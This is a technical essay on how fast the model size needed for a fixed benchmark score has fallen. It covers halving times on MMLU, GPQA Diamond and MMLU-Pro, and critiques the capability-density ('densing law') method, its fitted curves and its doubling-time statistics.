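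PaLM would have been the right starting point if the threshold had been 68% on MMLU. It scored 69.3% and Phi-3-mini scored 68.8%, while Chinchilla fell half a point short of 68%. Among models of known size, the 142-fold fall is therefore a reasonable figure for a 68% threshold, though a poor one for 60%. But different testers' scores for the same model can vary by more than half a point. Microsoft, for example, got 61.7% for Mistral 7B, while its developers got 60.1%. With a slightly different prompt, Chinchilla might have reached 68%, and the fall would again have been 18-fold.

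### GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro in 2025

MMLU became too easy to separate the better models, so later series need harder tests. Epoch AI published a table of models small enough for a consumer graphics card, with dates, sizes and scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. It runs to August 2025. (Epoch AI compiled it to study the lag behind the frontier, but it serves for fixed scores too.)

For 60% on GPQA Diamond, the series has three steps:

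- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 33B parameters, 62.0%, 22 January 2025
- EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, 7.8B parameters, 62.6%, 19 March 2025
- Hunyuan-4B, 4.2B parameters, 61.1%, 4 August 2025

The size fell 7.9-fold in 194 days, a halving time of 65 days. Two of the three halvings came in the first 56 days. The step from EXAONE-Deep-7.8B to Hunyuan-4B took the remaining 138 days and was less than one halving, so the pace slowed to about 155 days per halving.

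Lowering the bar to 57% roughly doubles the halving time, to 128 days. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 15B model from December 2024, scored 57.5%, so the series now starts six weeks earlier, with 15B parameters instead of 33B. It still ends with Hunyuan-4B. Phi-4 missed the 60% bar by about five of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. The standard error of a score near 60% is about 3.5 points, so Phi-4 could easily have passed the bar on another set of equally hard questions.

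MMLU-Pro gives a slower rate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with 15B parameters, scored 74% in January 2025, and an 8.2B successor built on a newer Qwen model scored 74% on 28 May. That is 0.87 halvings in 126 days, or 145 days per halving. The 33B version, released the same day as the 15B one, also scored 74%. Mistakenly starting from the 33B version would give 63 days per halving, which happens to be very close to the GPQA result.

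Because each series has so few steps, the gaps between the usual model sizes also add error. Developers tend to release models at sizes such as 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B, roughly a factor of two apart, so a series can easily be off by half a halving at either end. For the GPQA series, which has three halvings, a total error of one halving would put the true halving time anywhere between 49 and 98 days. For the MMLU-Pro series, which has less than one halving, the same error means the halving time could be almost anything.

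The two tests also disagree about particular models. These five are all close to 60% on GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunyuan-4B | 4.2B | 61.1% | 51.9% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 7.5B | 60.1% | 57.8% |
| MiMo RL 0530 | 7.8B | 60.6% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | 8.2B | 61.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 14B (reasoning) | 15B | 60.0% | 77.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, Hunyuan-4B equals a model more than three times its size. On MMLU-Pro, it scores two points below Phi-3-medium, a 14B model from April 2024 that scored 54%. Hunyuan-4B came out 15 months later and is 3.3 times smaller, so on MMLU-Pro the halving time for parameters is about nine months at best.

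Some of the disagreement may come from the table. Most of its scores are whole numbers, but Hunyuan-4B's MMLU-Pro score has two decimals, so that score probably comes from the developer, Tencent, and may be for the base version. If so, the tuned version would do better. A real difference is also plausible, because MMLU-Pro covers many subjects and needs broad knowledge, while long reasoning helps a lot with the science problems in GPQA. Jiang and colleagues found a similar split in 2023, when they worked out how large a Llama 2 model would have to be to match Mistral 7B. It would have to be more than three times Mistral's size for reasoning, reading comprehension and MMLU, but only 1.9 times for factual knowledge. They suspected that a small model can store only a limited amount of knowledge.

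### Small models released in 2026

Qwen3.5-4B can extend both series. Its developer, Qwen, reports scores of 79.1% on MMLU-Pro and 76.2% on GPQA Diamond in a results table that Mirai reproduces with a compressed version of the model. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, had results for the model by 5 March 2026.

It hardly changes the GPQA series, because Hunyuan-4B had already reached 60% with about the same number of parameters seven months earlier. The score at that size has since risen by 15 points, but only a threshold above 60% can show that improvement. The next table therefore uses three thresholds on each test. For each threshold, it starts with the first model in Epoch AI's table to reach it and ends in March 2026 with Qwen3.5-4B, or with Qwen3.5-9B if the 4B model falls short.

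| Score to reach | First model | Model in March 2026 | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond, 60% | 33B, January 2025 | 4B | 4.4 months |
| GPQA Diamond, 68% | 15B, April 2025 | 4B | 5.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, 74% | 32B, July 2025 | 4B | 2.6 months |
| MMLU-Pro, 74% | 15B, January 2025 | 4B | 7.0 months |
| MMLU-Pro, 79% | 33B, April 2025 | 4B | 3.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, 80% | 32B, July 2025 | 9B | 4.2 months |

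The median halving time is 4.3 months. The two rows with the longest halving times are those in which the first model to reach the threshold happened to have 15B parameters rather than 32B or 33B. Other small models may have reached some of the thresholds before March 2026, which would shorten those halving times.

The GPQA rows are less reliable than the MMLU-Pro rows because they mix sources that disagree. For gpt-oss-20b, Epoch AI's table lists 62% on GPQA Diamond, while OpenAI and Qwen both report 71.5%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, the table lists 71% and Qwen reports 73.4%. On MMLU-Pro, the sources agree to within a point for both models. If Qwen's GPQA figure for Qwen3.5-4B is also up to ten points higher than Epoch AI's sources would give, the model would still reach 60% but might not reach 68%, and the halving times for 68% and 74% would no longer hold.

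Other 2026 models add less to the comparison. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, with 8B total parameters, scores 69.4% on MMLU-Pro, below even the 74% bar. Raschka reports that Nanbeige 4.1 3B, released in February 2026, is well ahead of Qwen3 on its developer's own tests. Most of its gains over its predecessor, Nanbeige 4 3B, come from additional tuning after pre-training. If it clears 60% on GPQA Diamond, it would take the series from 4.2B to 3B parameters, about half a halving on a log scale.

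In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated the 2.6B-parameter MiniCPM5-2B the best open-weight model below 4B. It scored 15 on the company's Intelligence Index, one point less than Ling 3.0 Tiny, which is about three times its size. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, which uses a newer index, puts K2 Horizon 3.7B and MiniCPM5-2B at the top, followed by LFM3-1.7B and Qwen3 4B 2507.

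An index score doesn't show whether a model reaches 60% on GPQA Diamond or 74% on MMLU-Pro, but the sizes of these models limit how much this could matter. The table extends both series to 5 December 2026 under two assumptions.

| Series | If 4B is still the smallest size | If LFM3-1.7B also clears the bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond, 60%, from 33B in January 2025 | 7.4 months | 5.2 months |
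| MMLU-Pro, 74%, from 15B in January 2025 | 11.7 months | 7.1 months |

Even under the generous assumption, the 65-day halving time of 2025 did not last. If it had continued after Hunyuan-4B, a model with about 23 million parameters, roughly a seventieth the size of GPT-2, would now score 60% on GPQA Diamond.

A series that ends at its latest record overstates how fast the required size fell, because it leaves out the time since then without a new record. The 65-day figure had this problem from the start, since it ends on the day Hunyuan-4B came out. The long series, however, probably understate how far the required size could have fallen, because by late 2026 developers have little interest in a score that was hard to reach in January 2025. They mostly use better methods to raise the score of a 4B model, not to build a 1B model that scores 60%.

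Index scores are even harder to compare over time than scores on single tests. In Epoch AI's table, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 scores 53 on the Intelligence Index as it stood in 2025. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the newer Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42 with reasoning. The score is lower because the index changed. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* explains that Artificial Analysis had replaced three tests on which the best models were close to perfect.

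The trend can disappear on some benchmarks. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, Qwen3.5-4B (March 2026) answered 12.8% of questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, Qwen3 4B 2507 (summer 2025).

### Starting from a model that was too large

Striking comparisons usually involve a very large model, which can make the halving time misleadingly short. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out on 17 August 2026 that this 27B model was one point behind GLM-5.2, with 753B parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, with 1.7 trillion. This is a remarkable result for a model that fits on one graphics card. But the DeepSeek model's name suggests that it dates from 13 August, only four days earlier, and a 63-fold fall in parameters over four days gives a halving time of 16 hours.

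That number is implausible because it clearly measures the difference between two developers' models rather than progress over time. Such differences also affect comparisons of models released a year or two apart, but they are harder to notice there. PaLM and Chinchilla came out a week apart with a nearly eightfold difference in size, and the 142-fold figure includes all of that difference.

In Qwen's results, Qwen3.5-9B beats gpt-oss-120b, released seven months earlier, on all five knowledge and science tests with scores for both. It has 9B parameters, 13 times fewer than gpt-oss-120b's 116.8B, which gives a halving time of 1.9 months. But Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, released a week before gpt-oss-120b, had already matched it on MMLU-Pro (80.9% against 80.8%) with 30B parameters. Starting from that model, the halving time on MMLU-Pro is 4.1 months. The number of active parameters rose between gpt-oss-120b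 and Qwen3.5-9B, because the former uses only 5.1B parameters for each token and the latter uses all 9B.

Comparing one developer's flagship models over time can err in the other direction. jhammant's *The LLM Time Machine* compares Qwen 2.5 72B, from September 2024, with Qwen 3.6 27B, from April 2026. The size fell by 63% in 19 months, a halving time of about 13 months. But the MMLU-Pro score rose from 71% to 86%, so most of the progress went into the score. Qwen3.5-4B is a closer match for the older model, though it also scores higher, and using it gives a halving time of 4.2 months. But 72B overstates the size needed in September 2024, because Qwen2.5-32B was already available and scored 70% on MMLU-Pro, only one point less. Starting from the 32B model instead gives a halving time of 5.8 months.

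A new estimate is safest if it starts with a list of every model that reaches the threshold score, sorted by date, and keeps only those smaller than all earlier ones. The calculation should then be repeated with the threshold a few points higher and lower. On GPQA Diamond, moving the threshold by three points changes the first model from 33B to 15B. In such cases, the range of results is more informative than any single result. The main calculation should end on the date of the analysis, and a second should end on the date of the last model kept, because the two usually err in opposite directions.

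## Turning a benchmark score into an effective parameter count

The comparisons so far need two models with about the same score, and most pairs of models don't have that. A halving time can't show whether a 4B model at 65% on some exam makes better use of its parameters than a 90B model at 90%. Capability density is an attempt to put both on one scale:

ρ = N̂ / N

Here ρ is the density, N is the actual number of parameters, and N̂ is the effective parameter size, the size of a reference model with the same score.

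Two models with the same score have the same N̂, so the choice of reference family doesn't affect how their densities compare. When the scores differ, the choice matters because it determines how many parameters an extra point adds to N̂.

Jiang and colleagues did a simple version of this when they compared Mistral 7B with Llama 2 models of different sizes. But Llama 2 comes in only a few sizes, from 7B to 70B, so this comparison can't give an effective parameter count for a model that scores above the largest or below the smallest. In December 2024, Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, the company behind the MiniCPM models, used two fitted curves to build a method meant to cover any score.

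### From size to loss, and from loss to score

They first trained six reference models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. Models this small mostly guess on a test like MMLU, so plotting their scores against their sizes would give a flat line that couldn't be extended to predict the scores of larger models. Loss is more informative, because a model that can't answer a question still gives the right answer some probability, and that probability tends to rise with size.

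Xiao and colleagues therefore measured the loss on the benchmark answers themselves. An answer is often just a letter or a number, so they had GPT-4o write out reasoning steps for the test questions. They measured how well each model predicts this text after reading the question, and then fitted

L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

This has the same form as the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, but without E, the irreducible loss that no model can avoid. N is again the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, α, b and β are fitted constants.

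The next step is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, from loss to score. It can be written as

S = d + c / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

- S is the benchmark score.
- d is the score of a model with a very high loss, which should be close to chance.
- c is the distance from d to the highest possible score.
- m is the loss at which a model is halfway between the two.
- k sets how steep the curve is.

The six reference models are too weak to show where this curve rises, so Xiao and colleagues used MiniCPM-3 models with 0.5B to tens of billions of parameters, including copies saved partway through training. They fitted the curve to the models below 4B, and it predicted the scores of two much larger ones well.

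To get the density of some other model, the calculation runs backwards. The sigmoid turns the model's score into a loss:

L̂ = m + (1/k) · ln(c / (S − d) − 1)

The loss formula then turns that loss into a size, with the training data fixed at D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

N̂ = ((L̂ − b·D₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

The density is N̂ divided by the model's actual size. The calculation doesn't include the model's own training data, so for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the gain from the extra text is counted as if it came from a better method.

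*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also predicts scores in two steps. It uses small models to predict the scores of a 7B model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13B model trained on 5 trillion. The small models took only 1% of the compute of the large ones. The predictions were less accurate for tests on which a model's score fluctuated during training.

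### A worked example

All the constants here are invented. N is in billions of parameters and D in trillions of tokens, so D₀ = 1.

- Loss formula: a = 0.6, α = 0.3, b = 0.2, β = 0.25
- Sigmoid, in percentage points: d = 25, c = 75, k = 10, m = 0.5

The exponents are at least realistic. *MiniCPM* (Hu et al., 2024) fitted a similar formula to the loss on ordinary text and got averages of 0.29 for α and 0.23 for β.

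Suppose a 4B model scores 65%.

1. The score is 40 points above chance, and 75/40 − 1 = 0.875. The natural logarithm of 0.875 is −0.134, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.0134 = 0.4866.
2. A trillion tokens leave a data term of 0.2. Subtracting it leaves 0.2866, the part of the loss that more parameters could remove (the reducible loss).
3. Dividing by a gives 0.4777.
4. Raising that to the power −1/0.3, or −3.33, gives 11.7. The effective size is 11.7B.
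5. The density is 11.7 / 4, or 2.9.

Two more points would raise the density from 2.9 to 3.3, an increase of 14%. A 90B model that scores 90% also has a density of 2.9, but two more points would raise it to 6.8.

| Score | Loss | Reducible loss | Effective size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.764 | 0.564 | 1.2B |
| 32% | 0.727 | 0.527 | 1.5B |
| 65% | 0.487 | 0.287 | 11.7B |
| 67% | 0.476 | 0.276 | 13.3B |
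| 90% | 0.313 | 0.113 | 263B |
| 92% | 0.287 | 0.087 | 613B |
| 94% | 0.256 | 0.056 | 2,750B |

Two problems arise near the ceiling. The sigmoid is flatter there, so a two-point gain in score corresponds to a larger drop in loss (0.025 between 90% and 92%, compared with 0.011 between 65% and 67%). There is also less reducible loss left, so a given drop is a larger share of it. The reducible loss falls by 4% when the score rises from 65% to 67%, and by 22% when it rises from 90% to 92%.

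The inversion then magnifies these percentages, because it raises the reducible loss to the power −1/α. With α = 0.3, cutting the reducible loss by 1% adds about 3.4% to the effective size. The magnification is worse when α is smaller. With the α of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, the same cut would add 14%.

Above 96.4%, these constants don't give an effective parameter count. The reducible loss reaches zero at that score, so even an infinitely large reference model trained on a trillion tokens couldn't score higher. At 96%, the effective size is 417 trillion parameters, which is obviously not a meaningful measurement.

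The problem is milder near chance. Raising the score from 30% to 32% adds 25% to the effective size, mostly because the sigmoid is flat there too.

Xiao and colleagues estimate that density doubles every 3.3 months. At that rate, a 14% error in density equals about two and a half weeks of progress, and the error at a score of 90% equals four months. A couple of points of noise therefore matter little when scores are in the middle of the range, but can hide the trend when they aren't.

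### Extrapolating from 0.8B parameters

The largest reference model has 0.8B parameters, and no reference model was trained on more than 48 billion tokens. Gemma-2-9B has a density of about 3, so its effective size is about 27B, which means it supposedly matches a 27B reference model that nobody trained. That model would be 34 times the size of the largest real one, and the trillion tokens in the formula are 21 times the 48 billion maximum.

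That is a long extrapolation. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and could predict the loss of models about ten times as large, but predictions beyond that were unreliable. When they repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 training runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out. The estimates of irreducible loss differed most.

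Leaving this constant term out of the density formula implies that a large enough model with enough data could predict the answer texts perfectly. That can't be right, because GPT-4o could have worded its reasoning in many other ways. Hu and colleagues, whose MiniCPM work comes from the same group, included such a constant when they fitted the loss on ordinary text.

In the invented example, suppose the parameter term is really 0.1 + 0.503·N^(−0.327) instead of 0.6·N^(−0.3). The two curves differ by at most 2.5% between 5 million and 0.8 billion parameters, so they would be hard to tell apart with six noisy reference models. But at a score of 65%, using the curve with the constant raises the effective size from 11.7B to 21B parameters and the density from 2.9 to 5.2. At 90%, it raises the effective size from 263B to more than 70 trillion.

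Adding the constant to the fit wouldn't easily solve the problem, because small models constrain it poorly. The effective size is also sensitive to the data term. If that term were 0.22 instead of 0.20 at a trillion tokens, the effective size at 65% would be 14.9B, and the effective size at 90% would nearly double.

Small models are also hard to train well. Lourie and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they found no usable scaling law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If the smallest reference models had poor settings, their losses would be too high and the fitted curve too steep. The curve would then underestimate the losses of large reference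 models.

Poor settings and the missing constant would both make the density estimates too low, especially at high scores. The estimates are therefore less trustworthy, but these errors don't suggest that the growth in density is exaggerated.

The check on two large MiniCPM-3 models tested only the sigmoid, which takes a measured loss as its input. It didn't test whether the reference recipe at 27B parameters would reach the loss that the first formula predicts. Testing that would require training at least one reference model of several billion parameters on a trillion tokens and measuring its loss.

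### Does the same loss mean the same score?

The curve from size to loss comes from the reference models, while the curve from loss to score comes from the MiniCPM-3 models, which were trained on different data. Combining the curves works only if a reference model and a MiniCPM-3 model with the same loss would also get the same score.

Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal pre-training loss have about equal abilities, even if their architectures differ, but only when they are trained on the same data. The density method compares models trained on different data. It uses the loss on the answers, which should be more closely tied to the score than the loss on general text, but it is unclear how much this reduces the problem.

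The sigmoid is an assumption too. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises logistic curves from average loss to test scores as too rigid, though they are reasonable for a score that rises from chance and then levels off. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) warns that sudden jumps in ability complicate any method that uses a single curve from loss to accuracy. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that test scores closely followed a linear scaling law only 39% of the time. That figure is for straight lines, sometimes fitted after transforming the scores, so it doesn't measure how often sigmoids fit. But they also found that seemingly harmless changes in the set-up could completely change the trend, so a curve borrowed from other models may not fit.

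*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a more careful version of the same procedure, following Meta's method for Llama 3. It fits a separate sigmoid for each benchmark, repeats the fit on random resamples of the data to measure how much the curve moves, and carries that uncertainty through to the final prediction. Anyone computing densities could do the same and report a range, but the true uncertainty would be larger because resampling won't reveal a missing constant or a wrong curve.

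### A yardstick from one developer

The reference models have a density of 1 by definition, so a density of 3 means that a reference model would need three times as many parameters to match the score. It is weak evidence of how close a model is to the best possible use of its parameters. The 2026 blog post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, which is mainly about Li's way of estimating model sizes, calls the densing law suspicious partly because the reference models are "a family of tiny in-house models". It makes the point in a footnote and doesn't test it.

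If another recipe needed exactly twice as many parameters for every score, all densities would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But recipes can also differ in the exponent α. If α were 0.25 instead of 0.3, with the same data term, every ratio between two effective sizes would be raised to the power 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. Among models of equal actual size, a doubling time of 3.3 months would become 2.8 months, with no change in the models or their scores.

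The method also assumes that models of different sizes have the same density if developers make them in the same way and train them fully. Researchers at Tsinghua University call this the core hypothesis of their work. If it holds, a developer could measure a recipe's density on a 1B model and know what it would be at 100B.

A model family has a single density only if a better recipe multiplies effective size by the same factor at every model size, which means that α stays the same. Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers increase density by raising α, but that would make density depend on model size. If a new recipe raised α from 0.30 to 0.33, a 70B model would be 26% denser than a 7B model from the same family.

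The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a large model with a low density may just not be fully trained. Xiao and colleagues give this explanation for why Llama-3.1-405B isn't among the densest models. They may well be right, since developers can rarely afford to train such a large model on as many tokens per parameter as a small one.

### Five benchmarks

Two of the five benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues used, HumanEval and MBPP, test programming. The choice of benchmarks affects which models look dense. Hu and colleagues published scores on all five for MiniCPM-2.4B and Mistral-7B, the pair that Xiao and colleagues use to illustrate the densing law.

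| Test | MiniCPM-2.4B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 53.5% | 62.7% |
| BBH | 36.9% | 41.1% |
| MATH | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| HumanEval | 50.0% | 27.4% |
| MBPP | 47.3% | 45.2% |
| Average | 39.6% | 36.3% |
| Average without HumanEval | 37.0% | 38.5% |

The 2.4B model has a higher average score than the 7B model only because it leads by 23 points on HumanEval. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the standard error of a score near 50% is about 4 points, and the lead is too large to be luck. But HumanEval tests only how well a model writes short programs, and the 2.4B model clearly scores lower than the 7B model on MMLU and BBH.

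MATH was also too hard for most models at the time. In the same tests, Llama 2 7B scored 1.8% and Llama 2 13B 2.3%. Scores this close to zero are on the flat end of the sigmoid, where a few lucky answers can noticeably change the effective size.

Xiao and colleagues took scores from developers' own reports where they could. This saves a lot of work and means each model is tested with a set-up that suits it, but the set-ups differ. Mistral AI reported 60.1% on MMLU for Mistral 7B, compared with 62.7% in the table. On the invented curve, that difference would change the model's effective size by 16%. On multiple-choice common-sense tests, Hu and colleagues found that Mistral 7B did better when they compared the probabilities of the options, while MiniCPM did slightly better when it wrote out its answer, and they reported the higher score for each model.

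The size in a model's name can leave out some of its parameters. MiniCPM-2.4B has 2.4B parameters without its embedding table and 2.7B with it. Counting all of them lowers its density by 11%.

### Why only base models

Xiao and colleagues left out models tuned to follow instructions. Tuning adds differences that have little to do with the base model, such as the quality of the human-written examples. The tuning data may also resemble the test questions, which would inflate the score. There was also no settled scaling law for tuned models, and so no good way to extend a tuned reference family to larger sizes.

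These are good reasons, but the line between base and tuned models is blurry, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Many developers mix instructions and answers into pre-training itself. To measure the effect, Hu and colleagues took a partly trained 2.4B model and finished its pre-training twice, once with ordinary text only and once with high-quality text and instruction data mixed in. They then tuned both versions in the same way. The second version scored 50.9% on MMLU, compared with 44.6% for the first, and 42.3% on school mathematics, compared with 27.7%. On the invented curve, the MMLU gain alone corresponds to 41% more effective parameters.

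MiniCPM is a borderline case. Hu and colleagues describe three stages of training for the "base model", the last of which is tuning on about 6 billion tokens of instruction data. That data includes questions from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, which probably helps explain the high HumanEval score. MiniCPM's scores in the table above come from after this stage, but Mistral-7B is an ordinary base model. If Xiao and colleagues used the reported scores here too, as they generally preferred to, then one of the best-known points on the density trend compares a tuned model with an untuned one.

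Xiao and colleagues define density relative to a reference family because, they say, nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability. They also warn that five benchmarks cover only some of what models can do, that some developers optimise for well-known tests, and that test questions may leak into training data. They plan to use newly written tests to reduce these problems.

Excluding tuned models also excludes those that reason at length before answering, which many people now use. For these, Xiao and colleagues suggest measuring computation instead of parameters. Density would then be the computation a reference model needs to match the model's score, divided by the computation the model uses. A small model that writes very long answers would no longer look efficient just because it has few parameters.

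## Fitting a doubling time and testing its forecast

Once every model has a density, a growth rate takes only one more step. Xiao and colleagues plotted density against release date and fitted a straight line to the upper edge of the plot, which consists of the models that set a new record:

ln(ρ_max) = A·t + B

Here ρ_max is the highest density so far, t is the number of days since Meta released Llama-1 in February 2023, and B sets the starting level. The doubling time is ln(2)/A, or 0.693/A days.

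### The published rates

The first version of the fit used 29 open base models. It starts with Llama-1 because most earlier open models couldn't get meaningful scores on the five benchmarks. Llama-1 has a density below 0.1, and the densest models of 2024 reach about 3, so density rose at least 30-fold over the period, or about five doublings.

The paper's summary and main text give slightly different results for this fit, and the November 2025 journal version gives a third. R² is the share of the variation in ln(ρ_max) that the line accounts for.

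| Version | A | Doubling time | Growth in one year | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, summary | 0.007 | 99 days | 13-fold | 0.93 |
| 2024, main text | 0.0073 | 95 days | 14-fold | 0.912 |
| 2025, journal | 0.0065 (implied) | 3.5 months | 11-fold | – |

By Tsinghua University's account, the journal version covers 51 models and runs to April 2025. That the rate barely changed when the researchers added 22 models is probably the best evidence for the law. But the old models still make up most of the data, so a slowdown among the new ones would be diluted. If density doubled every 3.1 to 3.3 months until September 2024 and every 3.5 months over the whole period, simple subtraction leaves a doubling time of four to five months for the newest part. (This is rough, since the measurements themselves may have changed between versions.)

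Xiao and colleagues also check the law against a pair of models. MiniCPM-2.4B roughly matched Mistral-7B after 127 days with 35% of the parameters, and at 95 days per doubling the law implies 40%. The figures are close, but both model families are in the sample used to fit the line, so this is not an independent test. The match between the two models also depends on HumanEval, as the scores on the five benchmarks showed.

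### What a line through the records can show

A record can only go up. Any line through a series of records will therefore slope upwards, and it will usually fit well.

A high R² is weak evidence that growth is steady. In a noiseless series where growth suddenly slows to a quarter of its earlier rate halfway through, a straight-line fit still has an R² of 0.92, about the same as the published fit. A forecast from that line would overestimate the later growth rate by a factor of 2.5.

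The fit also uses few records. The paper doesn't give a confidence interval, but R² and the number of points are enough to calculate a conventional one. With eight records and an R² of 0.912, A would be uncertain by about 31% either way, and the doubling time could be from 2.4 to 4.5 months. With five records, the range would be 2.0 to 7.3 months. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes the points are independent, but each record has to exceed the one before.

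The first and last records affect the fitted doubling time most. Suppose the last one is MiniCPM-3-4B in September 2024, with a density of 3. The average doubling time since Llama-1 is then 114 days if Llama-1's density was 0.1, or 95 days if it was 0.05. "Below 0.1" is compatible with both. The true value is hard to estimate because early models scored close to zero on MATH, and the conversion from score to effective size is least reliable at such low scores.

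Records also favour models that were lucky or were tuned for the benchmarks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, give an extreme example called "Benchmaxx", a model made from Llama-3.2-1B. It scores 83% on BBH and 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next-best models made from the same base reach 36% and 8%. They didn't investigate the cause, but in a fit to records this one model would set the trend for its size. Leaving out tuned models, as Xiao and colleagues do, removes the crudest cases, but not models whose developers put benchmark-like text into pre-training, a problem their paper acknowledges.

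The last difficulty is that the highest density rises with the number of models, even when the typical model doesn't improve. Suppose the densities of models released around the same time follow a bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling. On average, the best of 3 models will be 0.8 doublings above the median, and the best of 30 will be 2.0 doublings above it. Going from 3 releases to 30 therefore adds 1.2 doublings to the record without any progress in methods, equal to almost four months of progress at the densing law's rate.

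In their 2026 post on Li's size estimates, the two critics of the in-house reference models also objected to the densing law. They said the analysis didn't control for obvious confounders and made statistical choices that inflated the significance of the result. They also asked whether the trend might just come from developers using ever more computation on small models. They left a full critique for another time and didn't say which statistical choices they meant, so their post adds little to the problems above.

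### Did growth speed up after ChatGPT?

Xiao and colleagues also claim that density began to grow 50% faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They based this on MMLU alone, with models going back to GPT-3. In their fit, density doubled every 144 days before ChatGPT (a slope of 0.0048) and every 95 days after it (a slope of 0.0073). They attribute the speedup to more investment and the spread of good small open models.

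This is plausible, and it agrees in direction with the comparisons between GPT-3 and LLaMA-13B, in which the size needed for GPT-3's score fell slowly until early 2023. But the number of models also grew enormously, which raises the maximum anyway. The type of model changed too. Few open models before Llama-1 had meaningful scores, so the earlier line presumably relies on closed models such as GPT-3 and Chinchilla, whose developers weren't trying to make them small.

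The difference between the slopes may not be statistically significant. If the earlier line is fitted to five records and fits as well as the main one, its slope could be anywhere from 0.0021 to 0.0075, a range that includes the later slope.

### A rate from all the models

A sounder estimate would keep every model. One way is quantile regression, which fits a line with a chosen share of the models below it. For each model, let r be the distance of its log density above the line. The procedure chooses A and B to minimise the sum of

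max(τ·r, (τ − 1)·r)

where τ is the chosen share. With τ = 0.9, a model above the line costs nine times as much as one equally far below it, so the line settles where about a tenth of the models are above it. A single freak model has little influence, because moving it further up doesn't move the line.

Zhang and colleagues use τ = 0.98, which suits their thousands of models. With 51 models, only one would be above the line, and the method would be nearly the same as fitting only the record-setting models. A τ of 0.8 or 0.9 makes more sense for a sample that small.

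The full procedure could look like this:

1. Calculate a density for every model, including the poor ones.
2. Fit the quantile line and note the doubling time.
3. Draw a new sample of developers at random, with repeats allowed, and refit. Do this a thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. (Models from one developer share data and methods, so drawing individual models would make the range too narrow.)
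4. Leave out one benchmark, recalculate every density and refit. Repeat for each of the five.
5. Fit the line only to models before some date and count how many later ones exceed it.

Nobody appears to have published this for the densing law. A simpler calculation gives some idea of the uncertainty. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* lists MMLU scores for 16 base models from July 2023 to December 2025, counting Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have the same score, once. The calculation adjusts each score for guessing, turns it into log-odds, and fits

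log-odds = a + b·ln(N) + c·t

by ordinary least squares, with N in billions of parameters and t in months. This describes the typical model and not the best one, but it needs no reference family. A doubling of size adds b·ln(2) to the log-odds and a month of progress adds c, so the doubling time is b·ln(2)/c. The fit gives b = 0.44 and c = 0.0526, or 5.8 months. The 95% interval is about 3 to 11 months.

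| Models in the fit | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| All 16 | 5.8 months |
| Without the two oldest (Llama 2) | 8.6 months |
| Without the three newest (Ministral 3) | 3.4 months |

The last row is close to the densing law and covers a similar period, up to January 2025. This match alone doesn't confirm the law, because the same fit overestimates later scores. It predicts that an 8B base model would score 83% on MMLU in April 2025, but Qwen3-8B scored 76.9%. For December 2025 it predicts 91%, but Ministral 3 8B scored 76.1%. MMLU's ceiling may explain some of the shortfall, though 77% is well below that ceiling.

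### Fitting one period and testing the next

Zhang and colleagues carried out the last step of that procedure, though mostly with training compute in place of parameters. They divided tuned open models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to the 98th percentile of scores in each period, and measured what share of the next period's models stayed below it. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and BBH, that share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard MATH problems, more than the intended 2% of newer models exceeded the old curve.

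A stable curve for compute doesn't contradict the densing law, because density can still rise if developers spend more compute on each parameter. The curves for model size are more relevant. At a fixed size, scores on MATH and on an instruction-following test rose at first and then levelled off in the later periods.

The last three periods are each three months long, so the law implies nearly one doubling per period. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how size affects MMLU-Pro scores implies that a doubling adds about 8 points for a model scoring near 50%. Gains that large every quarter should be easy to see. However, many models in each period are new versions of old base models, and these can hide progress in newer base models. The last period alone has 197 models made from Llama 3 8B, which was almost a year old by then.

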